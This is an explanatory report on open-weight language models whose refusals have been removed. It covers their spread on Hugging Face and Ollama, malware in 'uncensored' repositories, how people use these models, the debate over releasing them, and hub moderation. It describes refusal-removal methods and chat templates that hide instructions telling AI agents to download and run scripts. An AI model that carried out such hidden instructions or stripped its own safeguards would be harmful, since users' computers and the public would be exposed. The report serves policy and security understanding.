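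Sokhansanj explains that Hugging Face publishes the number of downloads for each repository but not the number of people who made them. Somebody who runs a model on rented computers may download it again each time they start a new one, so one person can generate many downloads. The count can also be too low, because some repositories' counts are hidden and a company that downloads a model once can serve it to any number of customers. Companies seem to have rarely hosted modified models in this way, at least in October 2025, when Sokhansanj found only one among 529 models on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many providers.

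Downloads are also much more concentrated than a count of repositories suggests. In Sokhansanj's collection, the top 5% of providers received over 60% of downloads. 10a Labs repeats this figure as a share of the models, which would instead mean that a few accounts had made most of them.

People can also inflate download counts on purpose. In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found a repository that imitated an OpenAI model and installed software to steal passwords and other data. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, enough to make it the top trending repository on the site. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) considers the download count "likely artificially inflated". A high count helps an attacker because visitors take it as a sign that others have found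 the model safe. Researchers later linked six more repositories to similar malware, one of which had "uncensored" in its name.

### Malware in "uncensored" repositories

People who download a modified model usually get it from an account they know little about, and attackers have taken advantage of this. The security researcher Düzgün (November 2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads in total. At least four of the five had "uncensored" or "abliterated" in their names, and one used the name of a well-known producer.

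Two of the repositories contained a Windows trojan, a program that gives an attacker control of the victim's computer. The attacker had added it to the end of the GGUF file, after the weights. Programs that run models don't read that part, so the model loaded and worked normally. At first, nothing started the trojan. The attacker later changed the chat template so that the model began its answers with a command that would unpack and launch the trojan if the user ran it. *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026) lists the trojan's capabilities, including stealing saved passwords, recording keystrokes, taking pictures with the webcam and mining cryptocurrency.

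The other three repositories targeted AI agents, which are programs that let a model carry out tasks on a computer. Hidden instructions in the repositories' chat templates told the agent to download and run a script. Düzgün could not determine what the script did. This version is more dangerous than the first in one respect, because an agent with enough permissions might run the script without anyone approving it.

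The "victims" in the title of Düzgün's report are downloads, some of which probably came from the same people or from automated systems. The number of people harmed is unknown. Chatting with one of the first two models did not by itself infect a computer, since the user also had to run the command. Five repositories out of 3.27 million is a tiny proportion, though the scan could have missed malware hidden by other means.

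Anyone could add the same trojan to a GGUF copy of an unmodified model, so the attack did not depend on removing refusal. The label mattered because it attracted people looking for a model they could not get from the original developer. Users can get the standard version of a Qwen model from Alibaba's own page, but for a version without refusals they have to choose among strangers. Redistributors add another stranger between the maker and the user.

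Looking at the repository's page is not a reliable check. Pillar Security (2025) had warned more than a year earlier that an attacker could show a clean chat template on the page while the downloaded file contained a different one. And because the attack had two stages, someone who inspected the template soon after the upload would have found no command in it. Düzgün released a free program that examines a GGUF file without running the model, looking for extra data after the weights and suspicious instructions in the template. It can also produce a clean copy with the weights unchanged.

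Downloads had reached 2,807 by the time Hugging Face removed the repositories, according to 黃's *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*. All five were unavailable by 29 November, two days after Düzgün's report. On the same day, KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found one of the files still available from Ollama, a program for running models at home that has its own registry. The file's page showed 173 downloads, and its checksum matched that of the malicious file in Düzgün's analysis.

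## What modified models are used for, and the dispute over releasing them

When someone runs a modified model at home, nobody else sees the requests, so researchers study the programs people build around these models, the services they sell and what they write on forums. This gives researchers a fair idea of what people want the models for, but only a vague idea of how often people use them and how much harm results.

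### Programs built on modified models

10a Labs searched GitHub for public programs that run a modified model, recommend one or choose one by default. Its search terms matched 44,705 repositories, of which it kept 1,643. As in its survey of Hugging Face, 10a Labs used a language model to sort the results and did not check them by hand.

General chatbots make up 37% of the 1,643 programs. Cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs each make up 16%. The rest include 92 programs for sexual role-play or storytelling and 9 that generate malware.

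10a Labs classed 411 programs (25%) as explicitly malicious and the other 1,232 (75%) as ambiguous, meaning they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. It had no category for harmless programs. Most software could serve either purpose, so the 75% is not evidence of hidden misuse.

The 25% is also hard to interpret. A program counted as malicious if its author had designed it for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the absence of safeguards, and such content might include erotic fiction that is legal in most countries. Cybersecurity tools, malware generators and sexual programs total only 358, so even if all of them counted as malicious, at least 53 of the 411 must do something else. Without a breakdown, we can't tell how many of the 411 are meant for crime.

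10a Labs considers the removal of safeguards a deliberate choice even in the ambiguous programs. Whoever modified the model did choose to remove them, but the programmers who use it may have picked it for other reasons. 499 of the programs (30%) use one family of modified models, which 10a Labs attributes mainly to Ollama's registry offering it by default and letting programmers add it with a single command.

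The number of new programs rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The rise sped up in mid-2025, some months before Heretic appeared, and coincided with the growth of Ollama. Ease of installation therefore seems to have mattered more than the number of models available.

Most of the programs have attracted little attention. GitHub users had given them about 11,600 stars (a kind of bookmark), an average of seven each. But stars don't count everyone a program reaches. In 110 of the repositories, 10a Labs found references to Telegram, a messaging service where people can talk to a model without installing anything.

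### Paid services and criminal forums

Lin and colleagues first looked for uncensored models, then for the services that use them. Hugging Face hosts too many models to test one by one, so they built a graph of 17,104 models and the datasets connected with them. Each link showed that one item was derived from another, for instance by fine-tuning or merging. They started with 1,218 models they had labelled as uncensored and 171 labelled datasets, and trained a neural network to extend the labels along the links. For example, a model fine-tuned from an uncensored model on harmful data is probably uncensored too, even if its page doesn't mention this.

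This method identified 11,598 models as uncensored. Lin and colleagues checked a random sample of 84 and found that all were uncensored, so the share of wrongly included models is unlikely to exceed about 3.5%. The check doesn't measure how many uncensored models the method missed.

They then searched seven directories of AI tools, found 188 web applications and identified 543 models behind them. Of these models, 173 were uncensored, which led them to 52 applications that use such models. They found another 229 programs on GitHub and 32 listings on three underground forums.

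The web applications offer erotic role-play and storytelling, unrestricted chat, help with hacking, and malicious code. One role-play service reportedly has more than 14,000 active users, many of whom pay $19.99 a month. On the forums, people mostly wanted the models for erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking. Experienced members gave newcomers instructions and scripts for building their own alternatives to the chatbots that criminals sell.

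The forum listings are better evidence of criminal intent than the GitHub programs, because the people who post them are more open about their aims, but there are only 32 listings. Lin and colleagues also count erotic role-play and storytelling among the "cybercriminal activities" they study. Some of the material they found involved child sexual abuse, but erotic fiction about adults is legal in most countries, so their totals don't measure crime. Since their definition includes models that never had safeguards, some of these services may also run on unmodified models.

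### Reports of violent use

Claims about individual users are harder to assess. An NPR story carried by WXXI News reports an example from the Counter Extremism Project, a nonprofit, in which a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research the explosives needed to destroy a well-known building. The claim doesn't establish which model the person used, whether the answer was correct, or whether the person could have acted on it.

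The same story describes a cybercrime forum where one user wanted to bypass a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another recommended Heretic. Some criminals evidently know about the tool, but the exchange is not evidence that anyone made the calls.

*Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) provides firmer evidence, though it concerns AI tools of every kind. Hadley directs Tech Against Terrorism, which ran the July 2026 pilot test described earlier. The organisation's incident tracker lists more than 30 cases in which AI assisted a real plot or attack. The cases involve at least 11 tools, and Hadley links them to more than 70 deaths, without claiming that the attackers would have failed without AI. The cases can't be attributed to modified models, because people have also used popular chatbots with their safeguards in place to plan mass violence, as WXXI News points out.

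The lack of well-documented attacks involving modified models is only weak evidence that there have been none. Hadley notes that arrests and prosecutions reflect conduct from months or years earlier. Investigators can also request any logs kept by a company that runs a chatbot, whereas a model on a private computer leaves evidence only on that computer.

### Work that refusal hinders

Security testers often need to do what an attacker would do. For instance, they may need to write a fraudulent email to test whether a company's staff would fall for it, and a model may refuse to help because a criminal would make the same request.

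Even people who warn about modified models accept that they have legitimate uses. Noam Schwartz, chief executive of the security company Alice, told NPR that they can help with catching criminals and cybersecurity research. Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, the counterterrorism centre in Omaha, said police might use them to simulate terrorist attacks.

These users need a model that complies, but not necessarily one published by a stranger. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* reports that some security firms value ready-made models for advanced red-teaming, which means simulating an attack to find weaknesses. Others prefer to fine-tune a model themselves.

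Research on refusal also depends on removing it, since that is how Arditi and colleagues established what the refusal direction does. Young also argues for publishing edited models so that researchers can test defences and detection methods on the same fixed set.

Mistaken refusals affect many more people. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* reports that when Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, many customers complained that it refused harmless requests about cybersecurity and biology. Removing refusal altogether reduces such mistakes, but Wang and colleagues' partial edit also removed many of one model's mistaken refusals while leaving nearly all of the model's refusals of harmful requests in place. Complaints about mistaken refusals are therefore a better argument for selective edits than for complete removal.

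### A commercial service without refusals

Abliteration.ai, a company in Palo Alto founded in 2025, sells access to modified models on its own servers. In September 2026 it launched a version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Z.ai had released the month before. The company removed refusal by orthogonalisation and claims that this left the model's reasoning and coding ability unchanged. That claim warrants caution because other edited models have shown measurable losses.

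The company offers the model for offensive security work, red-teaming and testing AI agents. Its co-founder, whom SC Media identifies only as Devon, wants defenders to "move as fast as possible" by modelling what attackers do.

A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the models still won't write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm. Customers can also add a moderation layer with their own rules, which can protect their product's users but won't restrain a customer who intends harm. According to SC Media, the company is working on measures against violence but has no robust identity checks.

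The company promises on its page *OpenAI-Compatible Uncensored LLM API* that it doesn't retain what customers send or receive. A security firm with confidential findings would welcome this. But if the company keeps no conversations, it can't review them after learning of an attack, and without identity checks it may not know who the customer was.

Gizmodo quotes Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and podcast host, who called the service a "nightmare scenario" and predicted a grey market in mainstream models with their safeguards removed. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that US companies were selling access to dangerous capabilities without regulation. Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, compared abliterated models to "sociopaths" and predicted that people would use them for harm.

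A hosted service is easier to control than a downloadable file, because the operator can suspend a customer or shut the model down. It also reaches more people, since users don't need a computer that can run a large model. Hadley had warned two months earlier about this combination of a highly capable model, no refusals and access for anyone with an account.

In October, Abliteration launched a cheaper model, days after researchers disclosed two major flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about seven in ten websites (Wright, 2026, *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its 'Unrestricted AI' at the Worst Possible Time*). Developers were hurrying to repair their systems before attackers could exploit the flaws. A model that writes working attacks without refusing could help either developers or attackers at such a moment, so its benefit depends heavily on who the customers are.

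### Measuring what a release adds

Much of the dispute over publishing modified models is about marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do. Assessments of that risk depend on what one compares the release with.

Suppose that a malicious person could complete 20 of 100 harmful tasks with a web search, 35 by jailbreaking the original model, and 50 with a modified version that is already on a hub. With a new modified version, they could complete 52, which is 32 more than with a web search, 17 more than by jailbreaking, and 2 more than with the existing version. People who accept all these numbers could still disagree about whether the release was dangerous, depending on which comparison they use.

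Nobody has measured these quantities well for modified models, but the comparison helps separate arguments about publishing a modified version from arguments about publishing the original weights.

### The case for release

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, Heretic's author, told NPR in a story carried by WXXI News that AI models are tools. He said that a model processes and retrieves information much as a search engine does, and that criminal use is a consequence of its being a tool.

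Tech Against Terrorism's pilot tested this by comparing the models' answers with web searches. Hadley reports that 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond publicly available information. Nine gave accurate operational instructions. These models were therefore more useful than a search engine for at least some dangerous requests.

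The result is weaker evidence against publishing modified models in particular, because only two of the 27 models had been stripped of their safeguards. At least 13 of the 15 and at least seven of the nine were therefore standard versions, so some of the danger is present before anyone edits a model.

How much the edit increases compliance also depends on the subject. On average, the models in the sample refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two thirds of those about operational security, agentic planning and autonomous operations. One of the two modified models complied with every request, so its compliance rate was perhaps 80 percentage points above the sample average for explosives but only about 33 points above it for the other three subjects. These figures measure only compliance, so the added harm could be smaller if some of the extra answers were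 wrong.

Weidmann also objected that a very small group of companies decides what is acceptable, which he said creates a stifling intellectual climate. He warned that if only the powerful had unrestricted models, existing power structures would become permanent.

This argument is about who should decide, so estimates of the marginal risk of harm can't settle it. It is strongest when a refusal serves a political purpose. For example, a user outside China may see no reason why Chinese regulations should keep a model from writing the poem about Taiwan in Sokhansanj's test. The argument is much weaker for instructions on making a nerve agent, which few people of any political opinion would want a model to provide.

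Removing refusal also gives users less independence from the developer than the argument implies. Young cites research in which abliteration removed refusals but left a bias about Taiwan that depended on the script in which the text was written. A modified model may therefore answer every question and still give the developer's preferred view.

The argument about power is a more direct argument for letting people edit models for themselves than for distributing the results, because someone who objects to a company's rules can change their own copy without publishing it. Heretic has automated the edit, which weakens the possible reply that most people would still depend on experts to make it.

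The remaining argument for release is that comparable models are already public. This argument is strongest for a second or third modified version of the same model, because anyone who wants a modified version can already download one.

### The case against release

Critics of release point first to how little skill the edit now requires. Schwartz told NPR that removing safeguards used to take a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory, but that anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop can now do it.

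*Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026) describes a test by Alice, a company Orr co-founded. Alice edited six models with Heretic and gave both the original and edited versions 110 dangerous requests, in categories ranging from biological weapons to phishing. The originals consistently refused, while the edited versions answered 96% to 100% of the requests. Orr concludes that a model's original safety training makes no difference to how well it resists the edit, and that any teenager could immediately get detailed instructions for making a drug or a bomb.

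A compliance rate can't support the claim about the teenager, because an answer may be detailed but wrong. The edit also doesn't always work so well. Young also used Heretic, and one of the edited Gemma models refused about as often as the original. Alice sells protection against AI risks, so it has a commercial interest in how serious those risks appear.

In May 2026 the Financial Times published the results of tests it had conducted with Alice. *Researchers Strip AI Guardrails From Google, Meta Models in Minutes* (Curry, 2026) reports that Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.3 responded to requests about creating a biological weapon after the researchers removed the models' safeguards. The tests are good evidence that the edit is quick, but much weaker evidence that the answers would help anyone make such a weapon, which also takes materials, equipment and practical skill.

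Easier editing matters less to people who only download modified models, since they never needed to know how to edit one. It matters more to people who want a modified version of a new or obscure model that nobody else has edited. It also lets people edit a model in private, so a hub has no upload to detect or delete.

Another objection is that copies of a modified model can't be recalled. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models they identified on Hugging Face had spread to five other leading platforms. But the original weights can't be recalled either, and anyone who has them can repeat the edit. Publishing a modified version therefore makes an already permanent capability more convenient to use, and that convenience is hard to reverse.

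Hunter worries more about the models' encouragement than about the information they provide. After watching demonstrations, he described the "bubbly persona" of some abliterated models, which might praise a plan to build a bomb. He fears the effect on someone with no other social contact. Preliminary experiments by Arditi and colleagues suggested that the edit doesn't change a model's personality apart from refusal. If so, the enthusiasm is probably the original model's usual friendliness, now extended to requests it would have refused.

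Hadley similarly argues that a person drifting towards violence might talk to a model for weeks, and that small corrections and reassurances could add up even if no single answer was decisive. The pilot couldn't measure this because it graded only one answer to each request. The concern is plausible, but the evidence for it is still mostly observation and argument.

Researchers also disagree about whether terrorists would adopt the technology. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, whom Hadley cites, argue that generative AI makes terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do, and that terrorists have historically preferred tools that are accessible, cheap and simple. Hadley accepts nearly all of this but draws the opposite conclusion, because a modified model on a private computer has those qualities and is also hard to detect.

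That description fits small models better than large ones. A model with a few billion parameters is cheap to run and private, but it knows less and reasons less well than a larger one. The most capable open-weight models need hardware that few individuals have. Hadley's conclusion therefore depends on how dangerous the models that run on ordinary computers become, or on whether someone offers the larger ones as a service.

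### Whether "already available" still holds

The claim that comparable models are already available can be true for one release but not the next, because it depends on when the model is released and how capable it is.

The first modified version of a new model can't be justified in this way. Its maker can argue only that somebody else would soon have published one. This is a reasonable prediction for popular models, which people modify soon after release, but it isn't true of every model. Young's study included ten original models, and for one of them, OLMo-2-32B, Young found no public abliterated version by anyone else.

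If ten people are each ready to publish the first modified version of a model, each can truthfully claim that it would have become available anyway. None of them adds much risk individually, but together they make it almost certain that a version will appear. The developer's decision whether to release the weights therefore matters most, because once the weights are public, no single person's restraint makes much difference.

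Even releasing a modified version that no one has published before may add little risk if other modified models are just as capable. Someone planning harm needs a model that can complete the task, and rarely needs a particular one. The first modified version of an older, weaker model may therefore add less risk than another modified copy of a much better model that only a few people have modified.

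In *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, a University of Waterloo press release about TamperBench, the researcher Rambhatla warns that the consequences of removing safety features grow as models become more powerful. Rambhatla also regards open-weight models as essential to research and accountability.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts open-weight models less than a year behind the most advanced closed ones, according to WXXI News. The law firm Akerman, summarising the Financial Times investigation, gives a historical lag of six to 12 months. If that lag continues, a dangerous ability now found only in closed models will probably appear in an open-weight model within about a year, and people will then be able to remove any refusal that blocks its use.

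In cybersecurity, defenders can use closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers have open-weight models of the same quality. Security researchers in the NPR story said this delay may still give defenders an advantage. No similar repair protects against a recipe for explosives, so in that case the delay postpones the risk without reducing it much.

Moonshot AI published the weights of its model Kimi K3 in July 2026. Hadley describes a joint assessment in which the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the version on Moonshot's servers, with its safeguards in place. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack, compared with step 28.5 for the most capable American models. The safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a security flaw.

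If the model already attempts this work, removing its refusals would add relatively little in that field. Releasing the weights was the larger step, because Moonshot could no longer restrict who uses them. At 2.8 trillion parameters, Kimi K3 is far too large for a home computer. Hadley considers this a logistical barrier that would disappear once somebody with enough hardware offered a modified version to the public. For models of this size, the marginal risk of an edit depends mainly on whether someone hosts the edited model for others to use.

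The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends that developers evaluate a model's potential for harm before release. It also acknowledges that the abilities that make a model useful in medicine or research can serve harmful purposes, and that helpful and harmful uses are hard to tell apart once the weights are public.

### How researchers justified their own releases

Researchers already knew that fine-tuning could remove refusal when Arditi and colleagues published their method in 2024. The team acknowledged that their simpler, cheaper method slightly lowered the barrier, but they didn't think it substantially changed the risk of releasing open weights. They judged that the models of the time probably posed a fairly low risk of misuse and warned that this could soon change. They argued for publishing the method because scientists and policymakers needed to know how fragile refusal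 was.

They compared the method with fine-tuning, and it did make little difference for people who could already fine-tune a model. The comparison is harder to defend for everyone else. Because the method is a fixed calculation, it was well suited to automation, and Heretic later made it available to people who couldn't have carried it out themselves. By the time of the WXXI News story, Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models, compared with about 600 in 2024. Some of that growth would probably have happened through fine-tuning anyway, and nobody knows how much harm the growth has caused. Publishing the method also made it possible to develop defences against it.

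Young's study produced 46 edited models, including four controls, and Young had to decide whether to release them as well as the method. Young published 36 without restrictions, restricted access to five and withheld five.

Young's main justification is that refusal-free versions of nine of the ten original models were already public. Young tested public versions of five of the nine, and some worked better than Young's own edits. Young didn't test how well the public versions of the other four worked, and so claims only that comparable models exist, not that they are equally effective.

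Publishing the weights also lets other researchers check the study's measurements. The settings alone aren't enough for this, because the results changed when Young rebuilt some of the models from their stored settings on different hardware. Young kept the models' answers to harmful requests private, since checking the measurements doesn't require making those answers public.

Most of the released models have licences that restrict their use. Young acknowledges that a licence is not a technical control. Lin and colleagues found that services were breaching the licences of at least 25.5% of the open uncensored models behind their web applications, so the restrictions are unlikely to deter someone who intends a crime.

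The gate applies to the five versions of OLMo-2-32B, the model for which Young had found no public alternative. Anyone who requests access must log in to Hugging Face and share their contact details, and the site then approves the request automatically. The gate records who obtained the weights but, as Young states, doesn't limit who can get them.

The five withheld models are versions of Gemma-2-27B. Google's terms prohibit attempts to circumvent safety filters, and Young wasn't sure they allowed distribution of the edited weights, so withheld them. Other people had already published modified versions of that model, whereas the models Young released had no public equivalents. Young could have reviewed each request for the OLMo versions by hand, which would have given other researchers access while keeping some control over who else received the weights.

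## What model hubs, developers and lawmakers have done

Hugging Face hosts most of the modified models that researchers have counted, so its rules affect more of them than any other hub's do. Those rules mainly concern the purpose of an upload. Developers' licences and the law add some restrictions, but few apply to removing refusal itself.

### What Hugging Face prohibits

Hugging Face's content policy dates from 10 April 2025. *Hugging Face Content Policy*, an entry on the policy archive ConductAtlas, had recorded no change to it by 21 October 2026.

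ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* reproduces two prohibitions that could apply to modified models. One covers content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", and the other content "that attempts to transmit or generate malicious code".

Whether a model breaks the clause on unauthorised access depends on its purpose, because the clause uses the word "designed". A model that no longer refuses may help with an attack even if its maker never intended one. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, points out that stripping a model's safeguards doesn't necessarily mean designing it for cyberattacks. The clause on malicious code is less clear, because a model generates nothing until somebody prompts it. If being able to write malicious code were enough to break the rule,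 many unmodified coding models would break it too, because people can jailbreak them.

One duty in the policy, which applies regardless of purpose, is to take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" before uploading a model that somebody could use it to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. Removing every refusal, including refusals to write terrorist propaganda, increases that risk, so this clause comes closest to making missing refusals a violation. But "appropriate steps" is vague, and a maker might argue that a warning or an access gate is enough. The clause may also not bind most uploaders. ConductAtlas describes it as applying to all users in its summary but elsewhere labels it a duty on Australian users.

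Hugging Face can also moderate content that none of its listed prohibitions covers. ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation* quotes a clause that lets the company do so in response to "evolving challenges posed by advancements in Machine Learning". The clause mentions consent as a core value but sets no specific test, so the company could remove a modified model without showing that its maker intended harm. It doesn't have to, and makers can't tell in advance whether it will.

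### Reports and milder measures

Anyone can report a Hugging Face repository from a menu on its page by picking a reason, such as an ethical or legal issue, and adding a description. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, this opens a public discussion, whereas a report about a comment goes to the company's moderation team. The discussion lets the maker reply and other users correct a mistaken report, but it also draws attention to the model, which the person reporting it presumably wants fewer people to find.

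The company can delete a repository, disable access to it, or suspend or close the owner's account. Owners who disagree can complain by email or take the dispute to a certified body outside the courts.

Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* (2023) describes milder options for a model that users have flagged as high risk. The company may show it less prominently in feeds and on the trending tab, or ask the owner to make it private or put it behind an access gate. Lower visibility doesn't affect people who already have a link. Making a repository private stops new downloads from it but leaves everyone else's copies in place. A gate restricts access only if somebody reviews the requests, so the automatic gate on Young's edited OLMo models keeps out very few people.

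The newsletter also describes a "not for all audiences" tag, which puts a pop-up notice on a repository. Any user can propose the tag, but it appears only if the repository's authors accept it.

### What the company has taken down

Hugging Face set an early precedent for disabling a harmful model after a YouTuber released GPT-4chan in June 2022. He had fine-tuned an open-weight model, GPT-J, on posts from a 4chan board notorious for racist abuse, and had used automated accounts to post its output there. Hugging Face first restricted access to the model and then disabled it. GPT-J had no trained refusals, so the company was responding to what the new version had learned and how its maker had used it. The case therefore doesn't settle whether a model may lack refusals.

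Stokel-Walker reports that in early October 2026 Hugging Face took down a modified version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. The company did not answer questions about why it had removed that model and not others. In November the same account still offered another abliterated version of GLM-5.3, which was gated and had an almost identical name without the reference to offensive use. If Hugging Face removed the first model because of that wording, a maker can comply with the rule by describing much the same model less openly.

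The wording can't explain every decision, because several models marketed for offensive cyber operations stayed up. The makers of one claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware and keyloggers, which are programs that record what somebody types. That model seems clearly covered by the clause on malicious code. Hugging Face hasn't explained why it stayed up. The company may have overlooked the model, or it may accept such models for security testing.

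In July 2026, more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face carried tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", according to Stokel-Walker. Only one removal has been publicly reported, which suggests that Hugging Face generally tolerates these models, although other removals may have gone unreported.

A large redistributor has also disappeared from Hugging Face, along with the 936 copies that 10a Labs had attributed to it. 10a Labs treats this as a takedown but gives no reason for it. The disappearance is poor evidence of how Hugging Face applies its rules to modified models unless someone establishes that the company closed the account, and why.

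Hugging Face's response to malware was more consistent. All five repositories in Düzgün's report were unavailable within two days. The malware targeted the people who downloaded it, so the company didn't have to decide whether it also had a legitimate use.

### How well a clear rule works in practice

Hugging Face's rules are much more explicit about sexual images than about modified models. It prohibits sexual content made without explicit consent and any sexual content involving minors. An audit by AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, is therefore a better test of how closely the company follows its written rules.

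In *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) audited Spaces, small programs that people publish on Hugging Face and that anyone can run in a browser. On 25 June 2026, they collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 generative tasks. They then had a language model read the code of the Spaces that produce images or video. Only 3% of these showed any sign of checking the output, and none checked the user's prompt or uploaded image.

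The missing checks matter because the models behind the Spaces often do not refuse to make such images. The researchers asked nine models used by the highest-ranked image-editing Spaces to undress the person in an AI-generated picture, and seven did so in response to a plain six-word prompt. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) notes that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse this kind of request.

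Bouchaud and Semenzin also published a few image-editing Spaces of their own, which had no reputation and were not advertised for sexual content, and recorded what people asked for. Every request returned an error message, so the experiment produced no images. In a week they collected 1,081 distinct requests, of which 73% were sexual. In 83% of the sexual requests, people asked to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the uploaded picture. 6.7% of the sexual requests targeted a minor, which amounts to roughly 50 requests for child sexual abuse material.

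A language model classified the requests, and the researchers checked only some of its decisions by hand. The 73% is a share of requests, not users, so someone who received an error and tried again in different words could count several times. Bouchaud and Semenzin regard it as a lower bound because they had not marketed their Spaces as sexual. The share may be higher in Spaces marketed that way, but repeated attempts could have raised the figure. The researchers also looked for safeguards only in each Space's code, so they could have missed filtering by an outside service.

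Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to Hugging Face's chief executive two days after AI Forensics published the audit. She asked how the company reviews Spaces before they go public and how many it has removed, and requested answers by 20 August (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). She also referred to the company's reported replies to journalists, in which it acknowledged a "gap" in some developers' use of safeguards but said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible.

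AI Forensics answered part of that objection on 5 August in *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), which describes a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce such images, and reports that the prototype found Spaces that could. Testing each Space once is much easier than inspecting every request, so the company's objection to filtering doesn't rule out this kind of testing.

A hub could test language models in a similar way, by sending each upload a fixed set of harmful requests and recording how many it refused. This would catch modified models whose makers hide the edit. But testing a large model would cost far more than testing a small one, and the test would also flag base models that were never trained to refuse. The hub would still need a rule for what to do with the results.

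The audit gives some reason to expect uneven enforcement against modified language models, though it doesn't show how Hugging Face treats them. Enforcement is likely to be harder for these models than for Spaces, which run on the company's own platform. Hugging Face can't observe how a downloaded model is used, and the rule that applies to it is much less clear than the one against non-consensual images.

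Hugging Face acts on some specific complaints. In July 2025 journalists sent it links to models designed to make sexual deepfakes of celebrities, including some teenagers. It removed some but not all of the models, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

### GitHub, Ollama and ModelScope

GitHub hosts code for removing refusal and programs that use the modified models. Its Acceptable Use Policies prohibit content that directly supports unlawful attacks or malware campaigns, but expressly allow security research that could also be used for those purposes. A program that edits weights doesn't attack anyone by itself, so it is hard to argue that the prohibition covers it. The prohibition more likely covers the malware generators in 10a Labs' survey.

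It is less clear how Ollama and ModelScope treat models without refusals. Ollama evidently accepts at least some, since its registry has offered a well-known family of them by default. Its choices could matter as much as Hugging Face's. In 10a Labs' survey of GitHub programs that use modified models, the instructions mention Ollama for 43% of programs and downloading directly from Hugging Face for 14%.

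### Whether removal works

10a Labs argues that deleting the original upload of a modified model does little to reduce the model's availability, because other accounts have often repackaged it. A few redistributors make about half of the copies, so 10a Labs expects action against them to have more effect than action against producers.

A model stays on the hub until every repository containing it is deleted. In the survey, the three largest redistributors made 4,205 of the 8,164 copies. Deleting their accounts would still leave 3,959 copies and nearly all of the 3,471 originals, which anyone could use to make new copies.

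Finding every copy of a model is difficult even with a good search. If a hub has a 90% chance of finding each repository, independent of the others, its chance of finding an original and all nine of its copies is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The real chance may be higher, because copies often share a name or link to the original. Checksums can't match a quantised copy to its original, because quantising changes the file, but they can identify exact copies, as they did when KIberblick found one of the malicious files on Ollama's registry.

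10a Labs has not measured how a removal affects a model's availability. It says that copies of models from the redistributor whose account vanished persist elsewhere, but does not say how many. That account had made 11% of all the copies in the survey. If others had repackaged the same models, users lost very little. Otherwise, users would have to find the original models and quantise them themselves, which would deter some people.

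Broad removal would also delete unrelated repositories. If a hub had deleted everything 10a Labs' search found, it would have removed 5,367 irrelevant repositories. Closing whole accounts can be even less precise. Closing the third-largest redistributor's account would remove over 25,000 unrelated models.

Even a correctly identified model may have lawful users, such as security testers and people who study refusal. Arditi, who helped discover the refusal direction, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn" about these models. A hub could use gated access with manual review to admit researchers and turn others away, but somebody would have to assess the applicants.

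People can also move models to another host, so a ban by one hub can achieve little if a larger one accepts the same files. In May 2025 Civitai, a hub for image-generating models, announced that it would ban models made to depict real people, after pressure from payment processors. Its users had already begun organising to archive the models, and they stepped up the effort after the announcement. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that they then uploaded the models to Hugging Face. Civitai had promised uploaders a short period before deletion, which was fair to them but also gave everyone time to make copies.

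Taking down a modified model can still make it less convenient to find and use. This may matter a great deal, because growth in programs built on modified models closely followed Ollama's own growth. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but he distinguished this from making such models freely available to everyone. If a registry stopped offering modified models by default, some programmers would probably choose other models, even though the files remained available elsewhere.

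The benefit of removing a modified model from a hub probably also depends on the model's size. People can repeat the edit on a small model at home within minutes. Far fewer have the hardware to edit and repackage the largest models, so removing those before copies spread could have more effect.

### What developers can do after release

Developers can object to a modified model under its licence if the licence prohibits the change. Google's terms for Gemma 2 prohibit attempts to circumvent safety filters, and Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 3.2 prohibits removing safety measures. Alibaba and OpenAI released Qwen 3 and gpt-oss, respectively, under the Apache 2.0 licence. It requires people who redistribute a model to keep certain notices and mark the files they changed, but it doesn't restrict the purpose of a change, so removing refusal doesn't breach it.

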